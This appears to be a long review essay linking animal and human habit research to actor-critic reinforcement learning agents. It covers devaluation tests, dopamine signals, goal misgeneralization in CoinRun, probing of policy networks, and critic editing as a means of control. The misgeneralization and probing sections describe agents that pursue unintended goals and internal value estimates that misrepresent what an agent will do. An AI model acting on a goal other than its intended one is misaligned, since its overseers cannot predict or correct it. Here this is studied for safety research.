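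Silencing the dorsal striatum had a much smaller effect after three days of normal training than during training. Atallah and colleagues suggest that by then another part of the brain had begun to store the response. Neurons in the cortex could link the smell to the choice because the two kept occurring together, whatever reward followed. This repetition would be value-free, even though the rats first made the choices for food.

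### Dopamine signals during learning

The actor-critic proposal also requires a signal that carries $\delta$, and dopamine appears to carry more than $\delta$. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, recorded dopamine while rats learned that one neutral cue followed another, before either was associated with reward. Dopamine release in the ventral and dorsomedial striatum tracked errors in predicting the neutral cues. A $\delta$ computed only from rewards and values would have been 0 throughout this stage.

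Coddington, Lindo and Dudman (2023) proposed in *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action* that dopamine helps animals learn a policy directly. They played a tone to nine thirsty mice and gave them sweetened water a second after it ended, whatever the mice did. With practice, the mice collected the water faster, partly by preparing during the wait and partly by reacting more quickly when the water came. The researchers then fitted two simple models with the same number of adjustable parameters to this behaviour. One learned values, and the other learned a policy with a REINFORCE-type rule. The policy-learning model fitted the behaviour significantly better.

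The researchers also built a larger neural-network model without a separate critic. It compared how quickly the simulated mouse collected the water with how quickly the policy's own output predicted it would. The resulting error set the direction of each update, while a dopamine-like signal set only its size. When the dopamine-like signal carried the error instead, the model ended up collecting the water more slowly. Data from real mice gave some support to the idea that dopamine sets the size of updates. The size of a mouse's dopamine response to water in the first 100 trials correlated with how quickly it collected water at the end of training, but not with its later dopamine response to the tone, which researchers often treat as a sign of learned value.

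These results make it more plausible that animals can learn a policy without first learning values, but they come from comparing particular models, and a different value-learning model might do better. The mice also never had to choose between outcomes, because the water came regardless. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether a trained mouse's preferences contain information about how much one outcome is worth compared with another.

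#### A signal for unexpected actions

In Miller and colleagues' habit rule, habit strength changes in proportion to $d(a) - H(a)$, which is large for an unfamiliar action and shrinks as the animal repeats it. In *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025) looked for this kind of signal, which they call an action prediction error.

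Mice heard a burst of tones and chose a left or right port for a reward, depending on whether most of the tones were low or high. The researchers recorded dopamine in the ventral striatum and in the tail of the striatum, which lies at the back and receives input from the auditory cortex. Ventral dopamine responded to rewards much as $\delta$ would. In the tail, dopamine rose when the mouse moved towards the side opposite the recorded hemisphere. This response shrank as the mice learned the task. It was also smaller if the mouse had made the same choice the last time it heard the same sound, and larger when white noise replaced a familiar sound. Unexpectedly large or small rewards made no significant difference to the response, nor did changes in an action's expected value.

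To test whether the signal causes learning, the researchers triggered dopamine release in the tail as the mice made their choice. Over a session, the mice became more likely to choose the side the stimulation had reinforced. The stimulation had no immediate effect on the choice, which suggests it worked through learning. It also had no effect when it came with the outcome, and the mice did not seek out or avoid places where they received it, so they do not seem to have experienced it as a reward.

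This is more direct evidence for value-free repetition than a devaluation test can give. An animal that keeps pressing for worthless food may have learned from reward long ago, but here the researchers examined the signal during learning and found no sign of reward in it. Some doubt remains because the softmax actor's update contains a similar term, $d(a) - \pi(a)$, multiplied by $\delta$. If some other signal brought $\delta$ to the tail, the connections there could still learn by a policy gradient. Dopamine in the same region also responds to threats, and it is not yet clear how the two signals work together.

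A system that only repeats past actions cannot learn which port is correct, because at first the mouse chooses the correct port no more often than the wrong one. In simulations by Greenstreet and colleagues, this value-free system stayed at chance on its own. An actor-critic system learned the task alone, and learned it faster with the value-free system added. Real mice behaved similarly. Damage to the tail of the striatum slowed their learning and lowered their final performance, but silencing neurons there during individual trials had little effect until the mice were choosing correctly more than about 65 per cent of the time.

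Unlike the dorsal region that Atallah and colleagues studied, the tail of the striatum seems to be needed both for learning and for carrying out a choice. AP-5 in the tail impaired learning but did not affect trained mice, while muscimol did impair them.

In the simulations, the researchers let the actor's weights decay once reward errors became small, and control passed from the actor to the value-free system. The fully trained model still had values in its critic, but the links that chose its actions came from repetition. If the critic were deleted, neither cached values nor a cached policy would be in control. The links would still favour the rewarded choices, because the model had originally repeated those choices for their rewards. Greenstreet and colleagues point out that models of this kind predict insensitivity to devaluation, and cite evidence that monkeys keep similar associations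 for more than 100 days without reinforcement.

### Choosing between winning and avoiding a loss

In 2012, Gold and colleagues gave people with schizophrenia and healthy people a test like the one with levers learned in separate pairs. According to *COMPASS* (Yousefi, Paulk and colleagues, 2019), participants saw four pairs of landscape pictures over 160 trials. In two pairs, choosing the correct picture usually won a nickel, and choosing the other usually won nothing. In the other two, choosing the correct picture usually avoided losing money, and choosing the other usually lost it. Participants then chose between new combinations of the pictures without feedback.

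An actor-critic agent should learn little preference for a winning picture over one that avoids a loss. Suppose that in one pair the better picture wins 1 coin on 90 per cent of trials and the worse picture wins 1 coin on 10 per cent. In another pair, the better picture avoids losing 1 coin on 90 per cent of trials and the worse picture on 10 per cent. If the agent chooses at random at first, the critic's value settles near 0.5 for the winning pair and −0.5 for the losing pair. Winning a coin then gives $\delta = 1 - 0.5 = 0.5$, and avoiding a loss gives $\delta = 0 - (-0.5) = 0.5$, so both results strengthen the chosen picture equally.

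The difference in value within each pair is 0.8. An actor that sees each pair 40 times ends with a preference of about +1.1 for the better picture in each pair and −1.1 for the worse one, by the average-change formula from the two-lever example. An agent that stores action values would instead hold 0.9 for the frequent winner and −0.1 for the frequent loss-avoider. The table also includes a repetition agent that chose the better picture in each pair 90 per cent of the time. As before, $\beta$ is 3 for the action-value and repetition agents.

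| Choice in the new pair | Policy-gradient actor | Action-value agent | Repetition agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent winner over frequent loss-avoider | 50% | 95% | 50% |
| Infrequent winner over frequent loss-avoider | 10% | 65% | 8% |

The infrequent winner is the worse picture in its pair, but choosing it occasionally wins a coin and never loses one, so its value is 0.1, slightly above the frequent loss-avoider's −0.1.

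*Mechanisms Underlying Motivational Dysfunction in Schizophrenia* describes an experiment by Gold and colleagues in which participants chose between a picture that had frequently won and one that had frequently avoided a loss. Healthy participants chose the frequent winner more often than patients with severe negative symptoms (which include a loss of motivation and pleasure) did. These patients had no clear preference. Gold and colleagues fitted a model that combined an actor-critic with Q-learning, which learns action values. The fit suggested that patients with severe negative symptoms relied less on the Q-learning part.

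The same patients were also worse at learning about the pictures that won on 90 per cent of trials, although they learned normally to avoid losses. This makes the result harder to interpret, because the critical choice involved one of those pictures, and an agent that stored action values but had not finished learning them would also show a weaker preference for it.

Hartmann-Riemer, Aschenbrenner and colleagues (2017), in *Deficits in reinforcement learning but no link to apathy*, repeated the test with an easier task after five patients in a pilot study had all failed to learn the original. They used drawings of everyday objects and marked winning and losing pairs with green and red bars. They analysed 57 patients, in high-apathy and low-apathy groups, and 18 healthy participants. All three groups preferred the frequent winner to the frequent loss-avoider, and the groups did not differ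 significantly. The study therefore did not find the proposed link between apathy and the loss of stored values, although the coloured bars may have helped patients remember which pictures had won money.

All three groups also preferred the frequent loss-avoider to the infrequent winner. No agent in the table makes both choices. An action-value agent would take the winner each time, while the other two would be indifferent in the first comparison. Hartmann-Riemer and colleagues concluded that people combine learning from prediction errors with stored values. A simple mixture that took half its choices from the policy-gradient actor and half from the action-value agent would reproduce the pattern, choosing the frequent winner 73 per cent of the time in the first comparison and the infrequent winner 38 per cent of the time in the second.

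But replacing the actor with the repetition agent gives almost the same figures, 73 and 36 per cent. The test can detect a part of behaviour that doesn't follow absolute value, but cannot show whether that part is a cached policy or a habit of repetition. Even the evidence for two systems depends on how people feel about the outcomes. If keeping a coin felt half as good as winning one, the frequent loss-avoider would be worth 0.35. It would then rank between the frequent winner and the infrequent winner, and an action-value agent alone could produce both choices.

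Neuroscience News' *Inability to Integrate Reward Information Contributes to Undervalued Rewards in Schizophrenia* reports a related test that varied both the probability and the size of rewards. Patients with strong motivational deficits made worse choices as the difference in value between two options grew. A mixed model again suggested that they relied more on an actor-critic and less on action values. In the model, the actor's preferences depended mainly on how often an option was rewarded and much less on the size of the reward. A participant using these preferences could learn to favour a frequent small reward over a rarer, larger reward with a higher average value.

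### Repeated errors in human learning

Collins (2025), in *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, used people's mistakes to separate repetition from learning by reward. The analysis covered 594 people across seven datasets. In most of the experiments, participants saw two to six different pictures in a block and had to learn which of three keys was correct for each. They received truthful feedback on whether they were right. Participants could keep the answers for a few pictures in working memory, which holds a small number of things for a short time, but with six pictures they had to rely more on slower learning.

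Each picture had two wrong keys, which made it possible to see how people learned from errors. Suppose a participant has pressed the second key twice for a picture and the third key never, and both are wrong. Someone who learns from outcomes should now be more likely to try the third key than to repeat the second. Participants avoided their earlier errors when they had only a few pictures to learn. With six pictures, this tendency nearly disappeared in four of the five datasets that included blocks of that size. In two datasets, when people made errors late in learning, they pressed the wrong key they had already pressed more often.

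Collins first tried to explain this with a mixture of fast working memory and slow reinforcement learning. Even when the slow part ignored errors, the model did not fit, because working memory still helped people avoid some errors with six pictures. The slow part had to counteract this by making errors more likely. In the best model, the slow part strengthened the key a person had pressed for a picture, whether right or wrong. It tracked how often people had made each choice, much like the habit strengths of Miller and colleagues.

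In Collins's best model, the slow process treated correct answers and errors as equally good. A policy-gradient actor would not normally do this. An error earns 0, so it leaves the actor's preferences unchanged while the critic's value is 0 and lowers the preference for the chosen key once that value is positive. The actor would strengthen errors only if its baseline were below 0, like the agents to which Chung and colleagues gave too low a baseline. Even then, a correct answer would strengthen the preference for its key more than an error would.

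Without help, the slow process can't learn which answers are right. In simulations with two options, it chose at random when it acted alone, but it learned to favour the better option when working memory guided half of the choices. Its preferences then looked much like those of an agent that had learned from reward. An experimenter who saw only the final preferences could easily mistake repetition for stored value, particularly in tasks with two options, where there is only one wrong option to choose.

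Collins found the same division in a task where feedback was sometimes misleading, which makes it less likely that people had switched off slow reward learning because the original feedback was so reliable. Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026) found that models of human reward learning need flexible memories of past events, and that gradually updated reward predictions are not enough. *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* reports that, in a task with four options, a simple memory rule that overwrote the chosen option's old value with the latest reward could replace gradual learning about that option.

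None of this rules out slow value learning in people. A model with all three processes fitted Collins's data slightly less well but could still produce the pattern of errors. Collins also notes that people's choices depend on what they learned gradually from reward when they are tested later without feedback, after working memory has faded. Participants in the main experiments saw each picture only 10 to 15 times, so the results may not apply to behaviour that people have practised for months. The results do show that a person can gradually come to prefer a rewarded choice without gradually learning its value.

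### Using these designs with artificial agents

Some of these experiments answer questions that developers can settle by reading the agent's code. For example, repeating the muscimol experiment on a critic separate from the actor would reveal nothing, and the update rule specifies whether reward affects learning. A mouse may have a dopamine signal for unexpected actions, but that is no reason to expect a similar signal in an agent trained by policy gradient.

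Collins's analysis of errors could be more useful, because developers can know the update rule without knowing what a particular training run reinforced. If they kept a record of the run, they could check whether unrewarded actions became more likely after the agent took them. A baseline that was too low could cause this, and a frozen policy might retain the effect. Developers could not tell from the final weights alone whether the agent came to favour an action because of its rewards or because it happened to repeat the action early in training.

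Developers can give a frozen policy the choice between winning and avoiding a loss, just as they can give it the test with levers from separate pairs. They know exactly what reward each outcome gave during training, so they don't have to estimate how rewarding it was to keep a coin. But the new pair is unfamiliar input, and a network might favour the frequent winner because the pair happens to resemble one from its training. Training several agents with different pictures as winners and loss-avoiders would help to rule this out.

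A result halfway between two predictions would also mean something different in an artificial agent. In people, it may come from several systems, such as working memory and habit, competing to control the choice, but a deployed actor may have only one network that chooses. A single set of preferences with a gap of 1 between the two pictures would make the actor choose the frequent winner 73 per cent of the time, so that percentage would not show that it had separate action-value and habit systems.

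## Game-playing agents whose actor and critic learned different goals

In many game-playing agents, the actor and the critic are small sets of output layers on top of one large network. Researchers can keep both after training and compare them in situations the agent has never met. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2022) reports an early comparison of this kind, using agents trained with PPO to play the video game CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin earns 10 points and ends the level, and nothing else earns points.

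During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. It still avoided the enemies and obstacles, so it had kept its skills. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent stays competent in a new situation but acts as if it had a different goal from the one its training rewarded.

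Placing the coin in a random position in just 2 per cent of the training levels made the agent much more likely to go for it. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports that training on levels chosen for high regret also helps. Regret is how much less reward a policy gets on a level than the best possible policy would.

### The wall that the agent ran through

Langosco and colleagues then gave the critic 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a coin in view. Its estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. The critic had therefore also learned to rely on something other than the coin.

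In an ordinary level, the actor and critic appear to agree, because an agent that runs right as far as it can ends up at the wall. To tell their goals apart, the researchers made the wall passable. The critic's estimate peaked when the agent was just to the left of the wall. In all 114 cases in which the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept running right. An agent that moved to wherever its critic's estimate was highest would have stopped just before the wall, or come back after passing through.

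Suppose developers had deployed this actor and stored the critic so they could later use it to work out what the agent was trying to reach. From the critic's values, they would have concluded that it was the wall. That conclusion would have matched the agent's behaviour in every level with a solid wall, but not in the first level without one.

The critic's estimate was high at the wall because a critic predicts reward, and in training the reward, a coin, was always there. The high estimate therefore does not mean that the critic had the wall as a goal. In the test levels the prediction was wrong because the coin was somewhere else. The estimate fell beyond the wall, but this could have changed the actor only if learning had still been on, as it was for the two-lever agent that kept its critic.

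*Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021), an earlier account of the same project, points out that the policy can choose actions that lead to states the critic rates as worse. It also describes using visualisation tools to see which parts of the screen raised a CoinRun critic's estimate. The coin seemed to raise the estimate in ordinary levels, but generally did not in levels where it had been moved. Jacob Hilton pointed out in a comment that the network had trained on a slightly different version of the game from the one used for the altered levels, so the images were more unfamiliar than the researchers had realised. A critic's estimates in a new situation depend on whether the network still recognises what is on the screen, so they are harder to interpret in the situations where developers would most want to consult them.

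### Why PPO does not keep the two in agreement

PPO trains the actor and the critic with separate objectives. The agent plays for a while, and the algorithm then updates both parts using that batch of experience. For each action in the batch, let $\rho$ be the action's new probability divided by its probability when the agent took it, and let $\hat{A}$ be an estimate of its advantage. The actor maximises the average of

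$$\min\big(\rho\,\hat{A},\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}\big),$$

where the clip function keeps the ratio between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$. Langosco and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to 0.2. If an action had a probability of 0.5 and a positive advantage, this objective stops pushing its probability up once it reaches 0.6, and if the advantage was negative, it stops pushing it down at 0.4. The limit prevents one batch from changing the policy too much. The critic minimises the average of $(V(s)-\hat{V})^2$, where $\hat{V}$ is a target computed from the rewards that followed and the critic's own later estimates.

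The critic's estimates affect the actor's objective only through $\hat{A}$, which the algorithm computes only for actions the agent took in states it visited. Neither objective compares the actor with the critic for any other action or state. PPO's critic also estimates only state values, so it does not rank the actions available in a state. (Soft actor-critic does fit its actor to the critic's action values, but only in states from its replay buffer.) In a new state, the two outputs depend on how the network generalizes from its training, in which the actor and critic had to learn different things.

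In a straight corridor with a coin at the end, for example, an actor that always goes right would be optimal, but a critic that always gives the same value would be inaccurate. If the coin is worth 10 and the discount factor is 0.9, the value is 3.9 when the coin is ten steps away and 10 when it is one step away. The critic therefore has to detect how close the end is, and a wall beside the coin is a good cue. Both would be perfect in training, but beyond the wall the actor would still go right, while the critic's estimate could fall because the cue was now behind the agent.

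The CoinRun agents may have learned something like this. Langosco and colleagues conclude that the actor and critic have different inductive biases, which are tendencies to learn one pattern rather than another when both fit the training data. The actor and critic learned different goals even though they shared a large convolutional network, a type suited to images, and had separate layers only on top of it.

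### The surplus keys

In another of their experiments, the agent moved through a maze with keys and locked chests. It earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up one key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. In the test mazes, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys it already had, which were shown in the corner of the screen.

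This is closer to the rat that presses for unwanted food, because the agent kept collecting keys after they had stopped being useful. In a training maze with two keys and four chests, each key let the agent open another chest. In a test maze with four keys and two chests, the third key had no use. An agent with either a cached value for picking up keys or a cached policy would still collect it. Value-free repetition could also explain the behaviour, because the agent had picked up keys throughout training.

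However, neither experiment tested devaluation, because neither made an outcome less desirable. The CoinRun coin was worth 10 points throughout, and only its position changed. The test could therefore show which features of a level guided the agent, but not whether the agent would stop running for a coin that had become worthless.

Opening a chest earned the same reward in both kinds of maze, and a key never earned any reward. The mazes differed in the number of keys and chests, so every test maze was unfamiliar as well as having surplus keys. An agent could collect too many keys because it had never learned what to do with so few chests. A devaluation test would need to keep the maze the same and change only the worth of an outcome.

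### A devaluation test with two outcomes

CoinRun could be adapted for this purpose by placing a coin at one end of each level and a gem at the other, with the agent starting in the middle. The two objects would swap ends at random, so the agent could not learn to run right instead of running to the coin. Because a frozen policy can respond only to a change it can observe, two bars on the screen would show what each object is currently worth. The bars would vary during training, but neither would ever reach zero.

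After training, the developers freeze the agent's weights and set the coin's bar and reward to zero. They then repeat the same levels with the gem's bar and reward at zero instead, and a third time with both objects valuable. Unlike experimenters with rats, the developers could leave the rewards in place, since an agent with fixed weights and no memory can't learn from them.

The developers could also record the critic's estimate when the agent is next to the coin. Together with the agent's choices, this gives four possible results when the coin is worthless:

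| Critic's estimate beside the coin | Agent's choice | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | Gem | Both parts respond to the coin's new worth |
| Falls | Coin as often as before | The critic responds, but the actor does not |
| Stays high | Gem | The actor responds, and the critic would misdescribe it |
| Stays high | Coin as often as before | Neither responds, perhaps because the network does not register an empty bar |

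The second result would most resemble the behavior of a rat that refuses a pellet but still presses the lever for it. It would show that the new information had reached the network but had not affected the choice. Without the critic, developers would find it harder to tell this result from the last one.

Existing experiments contain parts of this design. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained PPO agents to find an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, then trained many of them on a second object. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects and counted which one it reached first, running 100 episodes for each of 276 pairs. They summarised each agent's choices by giving every object a score, so that the probability of choosing one object over another depended only on the difference between their scores.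 Scores fitted to some of the pairs predicted the more frequent choice in 90 per cent of the others.

These scores work like the action preferences of the two-lever agent, so a higher score need not mean that the agent expects more reward. Brown and Young found that preferences from the first stage persisted after the second, even for features that the second object did not have. They could predict much of this with a model in which a few preference-like variables followed a policy gradient, with no stored estimate of reward. But in the basic version of the experiment, the first object was absent from the second stage, so the agent had no chance to reach it and find it worthless, and nothing on the screen indicated that its worth had changed.

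*EVOKE* (2026) describes a test of whether a policy follows the goal it has been given. It uses 812 pairs of goals from 134 games that the agents had not seen in training. The two goals in a pair share the same state, history and available actions, but no action makes progress towards both. An agent gets a pair right only if it ranks a suitable action first under each goal, which random choice achieves for 0.3 per cent of pairs. The initial policy got 19.5 per cent right. In more than half of its errors, it chose an action that suited the other goal, which *EVOKE* calls a habitual error. Further training with altered goals reduced these errors to 6.4 per cent of decisions. The test does not change what an outcome is worth, so it is not a devaluation test.

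### Value information in the actor's features

An actor's network may contain information about value whatever the actor does in such a test. This is clearest when the actor and critic share most of a network, because deleting the critic then removes only its last layers and leaves the shared features those layers used. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) measures what happens when the two have separate networks.

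They measured information with mutual information,

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) + H(Y) - H(X,Y),$$

where $H$ is entropy. It is 0 if knowing $X$ reveals nothing about $Y$. If a level ends with a high or a low score equally often and the network's features always reveal which, the mutual information between the features and the score is 0.69. For value, Garcin and colleagues used the discounted reward that the agent actually collected from each moment until the end of the episode, and not the critic's estimate of it.

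The table gives their results for PPO on Procgen, a set of 16 games that includes CoinRun. Each figure compares a separate network with the network that the actor and critic share in the standard design.

| What the features reveal | Actor | Critic |
|---|---|---|
| Which training level the agent is in | −20% | +35% |
| Reward still to come | +37% | +41% |
| Which action the agent took between two moments | +23% | −48% |
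| Whether two moments are consecutive | −96% | +324% |

The two networks mostly specialise in opposite directions, with the actor's features containing more information about actions and the critic's containing more about the level and how it unfolds. But information about value rises by almost as much in the actor as in the critic. This is surprising because the actor no longer shares weights with a part that learns to predict reward.

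The 37 per cent rise mostly came from a change in what the agent saw, not from the actor becoming better at extracting value. Garcin and colleagues also measured how much information the images on the screen contained about future reward, and divided the information in the features by this amount. The shared network captured 89.3 per cent of the available information and the separate actor captured 90.1 per cent, which is not a significant difference. The images had become more informative. The critic still influenced the policy through the advantage estimates, and this apparently led the agent to states where future reward was easier to predict.

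The training schedules also differed. The shared network trained on each batch of experience three times, whereas the separate actor trained on it once and the separate critic nine times. Some of the changes in the table may come from this difference rather than from separating the actor from the critic.

Garcin and colleagues report specialisation in all the algorithms and benchmarks they studied. Their second benchmark was a set of simulated control tasks with distracting background videos. For those tasks they list settings only for PPO with separate networks, so they could compare the actor with the critic but not with a shared network. The evidence that value information rises after separation therefore comes from Procgen. With the two other algorithms they tested there, the share of the available value information that the actor captured rose from 86 to 94 per cent in one and fell from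 95 to 92 per cent in the other, but neither change was significant.

An actor doesn't need information about value to act well. Garcin and colleagues give the example of an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line and accepts or rejects each one. The best possible actor needs to know only whether the current part is defective, while the critic needs to know how many parts are left. If each correct decision earns 1 and the agent makes no mistakes, the value is 3 with three parts left and 1 with one part left, whether or not the current part is defective. A network that kept only the information needed for one of these tasks could not do the other.

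### Training value into the actor on purpose

Some algorithms deliberately put value information into the actor. In *Phasic Policy Gradient*, Cobbe, Hilton and colleagues (2020) wanted the benefits of sharing features between the policy and the value function without letting their training objectives interfere. Their agent has separate networks for the policy and the critic, but the policy network also has a value head, an extra output layer that estimates value from the same features the policy uses.

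Training alternates between two phases. In the first, PPO updates the policy and the critic as usual, and the extra value head plays no part. In the second, the algorithm trains the policy network to minimise

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\big(V_{\text{head}}(s)-\hat{V}\big)^2 + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big[\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot|s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot|s)\big].$$

The first term makes the features good for predicting value. The second penalises any change in the action probabilities, with strength $\beta$. The extra head and the policy share everything except their last linear layers, so this phase trains the network until a weighted sum of its final features estimates value, while the agent's choices stay nearly the same.

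The method learned faster than PPO in nearly every Procgen game. Cobbe and colleagues found that running the second phase too often hurt performance, which they attribute to interference with the policy. Moon, Lee and Song (2022), in *Rethinking Value Function Learning for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, note that the second phase also uses much more data at once, because it draws on everything stored since the last one. Garcin and colleagues think the variety of this data matters more than the value information. In their experiments, training the actor to predict value improved performance only when the batches were large and diverse, and they suspect that learning almost anything that holds across levels would help.

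If developers deleted both the critic and the extra head after training, the actor's features would still contain the value information. The developers could recover it by fitting a new linear layer to examples of states and returns. An agent trained this way keeps an estimate of value in a stronger sense than the two-lever agent, whose two preferences did not contain the overall level of reward. But the phase that added the estimate also held the action probabilities nearly constant. The policy may come to use the new features in later training, but their presence does not show that it does.

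### Information that can be decoded and information that drives choice

The two-lever agent can show how an actor may contain value information that doesn't affect its choices. Suppose its actor is a small network with a unit whose activity equals the state value, 0.97, and this unit adds its activity to both preferences. The preferences change from +1.2 and −1.2 to +2.17 and −0.23. The gap is still 2.4, so the agent still presses lever A 92 per cent of the time. A researcher could read the state value exactly from this unit, but setting the unit's activity to 0 or 100 would not change the probability of pressing either lever. State value, which Garcin and colleagues measured and the extra head learns, is the same for every action in a state, so it can affect choice only if the network combines it with something that differs between actions.

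Researchers therefore need two kinds of test, and *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) uses both to check whether trained policies track a hidden state in their task. The first fits a linear classifier, or probe, to the policy's features and measures how well it identifies the hidden state compared with always guessing the most common one. If guessing is right 60 per cent of the time and the probe 90 per cent, the probe has recovered three quarters of what guessing misses. This doesn't show that the information affects what the agent does, so the second test changes the features in the direction the probe uses and checks whether the agent's preferred action changes as predicted, compared with an equally large change in a random direction.

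In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) ran a test of the second kind on one of the agents that Langosco and colleagues had trained. This agent had learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always near the top right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, it sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. About halfway through the network, they found 11 of 128 channels, or grids of activity, that tracked where the cheese was. They replaced the activity in these channels with activity from another maze, then checked whether the agent's most likely action changed at the point where the routes to the cheese and the corner separate. It changed in 40 per cent of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11 per cent when it was in the same place.

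Raising just one of the 32,768 activations at that layer was often enough to send the agent to a different part of the maze. The experiments used no critic, so the link they found between an outcome's location and the agent's movements was stored in the actor. An actor with only a fixed preference for the top right corner would lack that link. However, the channels did not indicate how much the cheese was worth, and an agent could use them to walk to worthless cheese. Moving the real cheese also redirected the agent more effectively than editing the channels, so other parts of the network must carry the same information.

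For value itself, the two kinds of test can give different results. *Represented but Not Used* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2026) studied three language models prompted to cross a five-by-five grid while seeing only the neighbouring squares. A linear probe on the models' internal activity estimated how far from the goal each move would leave the model, given the obstacles it had seen so far. In 34 to 58 per cent of decisions, depending on the model, the probe ranked the best move first but the model chose a worse one. The reverse happened in less than 2 per cent.

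Although the probe's direction best reveals value, pushing the activity in that direction had only limited and inconsistent effects on the models' choices. Luo and colleagues had more success with a direction learned from how the activity changes when a square on the map switches between free and blocked.

The probe was trained on correct distances, so it may have computed part of the value itself. The models' activity also contained an accurate map of the squares seen so far, and a probe might combine parts of this map into a value that the model never computes. Luo and colleagues found that the probe did well even where a detour made straight-line guesses wrong, so it was not just estimating straight-line distance. This finding does not show that the model had compared the moves and then ignored the result.

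### Are an agent's preferences its critic's values?

*Human preferences as RL critic values* proposes that human preferences are largely the output of a critic in the brain. On this view, when someone values freedom, their critic has learned to give a high estimate to situations that involve it. The essay also expresses hope that a critic could make artificial agents easier to control. For example, developers could prompt an agent to think about human flourishing, then raise its critic's estimate for whatever was active in the network. They would be editing one component with a clear output, instead of rewarding good behaviour and guessing at what the agent had learned from it.

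A commenter objects that a critic governs what the actor learns, not what it does now. For example, the commenter doesn't prefer heroin and makes no plans to get it, although it would strongly excite their reward system. They think this preference is stored in the actor as a result of their past experience, so someone who studied only their reward circuitry would wrongly conclude that they wanted heroin.

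The heroin example confuses reward with value. A critic estimates total future reward, so one that had learned about addiction could give heroin a low value despite the immediate pleasure. The author replies similarly that when people think ahead, they imagine the consequences of taking heroin, and the critic estimates how bad those would be. The author accepts that habits can run without the critic, but holds that the critic still controls them because it trained them, apart from errors in how the training generalises.

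That exception accounts for the whole disagreement in CoinRun. The critic helped to train the actor, and the two were consistent in every training level, but the actor still ran through the wall. New situations are also where developers would most want to use the critic to predict the actor's behaviour. The commenter is right about a frozen PPO agent, because the critic has no influence on its next action.

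The essay's reply is stronger for agents that plan. The essay mentions both AlphaZero, which plays board games, and OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2, as agents with critics. AlphaZero searches through possible moves and uses its value estimates to judge the positions it reaches, so changing those estimates can change its next move. OpenAI Five learned with PPO and chose its actions directly from its policy, so editing its value estimates after training would not have changed its actions.

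If a PPO agent were still learning, editing its critic would have some effect, but the effect might not last. If developers raised the critic's estimate for a state that leads to no reward, the actor would start to favour steps into that state, but training on each visit would also correct the estimate. As with the two-lever agent's overestimate of food B, any preference the actor had already formed would stay in its weights until further training changed it.

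## Recurrent agents that adapt with fixed weights

A frozen agent that has memory and observes its own rewards can respond when an action stops producing reward, even without a critic or any change to its weights, so its behavior is hard to describe as habitual.

In *Learning to reinforcement learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) trained a recurrent network of 48 units, whose activity at each step depends partly on its activity at the step before. They trained it on two-armed bandits, tasks in which each of two actions gives a reward of 1 with some fixed probability and otherwise gives 0. Each episode of 100 choices had a new pair of probabilities. The network received its last action and last reward as inputs, and an actor-critic algorithm trained its two outputs, a set of action preferences and a value estimate. After 20,000 episodes, the researchers set the learning rate to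 zero and tested the network on 300 new bandits. Averaged over the five best of 100 training settings, the frozen networks lost less reward while finding the better action than two standard bandit algorithms did, but more than the optimal method.

### How activity takes over from weight changes

The better arm differs between episodes, so a network with a fixed preference for one arm would do no better than chance. To earn more, the network has to carry information from early choices to later ones in its activity. Training adjusts the weights over thousands of episodes until it does.

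A network with a single memory unit can illustrate the result. Let $m$ be the unit's activity, and suppose that each press of a lever changes it to

$$m \leftarrow 0.8\,m + 0.2\,x,$$

where $x$ is 1 if lever A has just paid or lever B has just failed to pay, and −1 otherwise. The preference gap between the levers is $6m$. The numbers 0.8, 0.2 and 6 are weights, which the developers freeze after training. If A has paid reliably for some time, $m$ is close to 1 and the agent presses A 99.8 per cent of the time. If A then stops paying, four unrewarded presses bring $m$ down to −0.18 and $P(A)$ to 25 per cent. The original two-lever agent had to change its weights, and needed at least 65 presses to become merely indifferent.

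The memory unit follows a learning rule with a rate of 0.2, but the rule changes activity instead of weights. Wang and Kurth-Nelson (2018) estimated such rates for a trained network on a task whose reward probabilities were sometimes stable and sometimes volatile. The rates they inferred from the frozen network's choices were orders of magnitude higher than the rate of 0.00005 used to train its weights. The inferred rates also rose in volatile periods, as people's learning rates do.

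In a bandit task, this faster process may just be caching value in a different place. The memory unit records how well A has rewarded the agent compared with B, but not which food A delivered. If that food lost its value while the agent was away from the levers, $m$ would stay the same until the agent pressed again, like a rat's cached value. The bandit results therefore show that a frozen policy can keep learning from reward, but not that it is goal-directed.

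### One rare transition in the two-step task

Researchers use the two-step task to distinguish planning from cached values without devaluing anything. Each trial begins with a choice between two actions, left and right. In the version that Wang and Kurth-Nelson used, left leads to state 1 on 80 per cent of trials and to state 2 on the rest, while right does the opposite. One state pays a reward with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. The reward probabilities have a 2.5 per cent chance of swapping before each trial.

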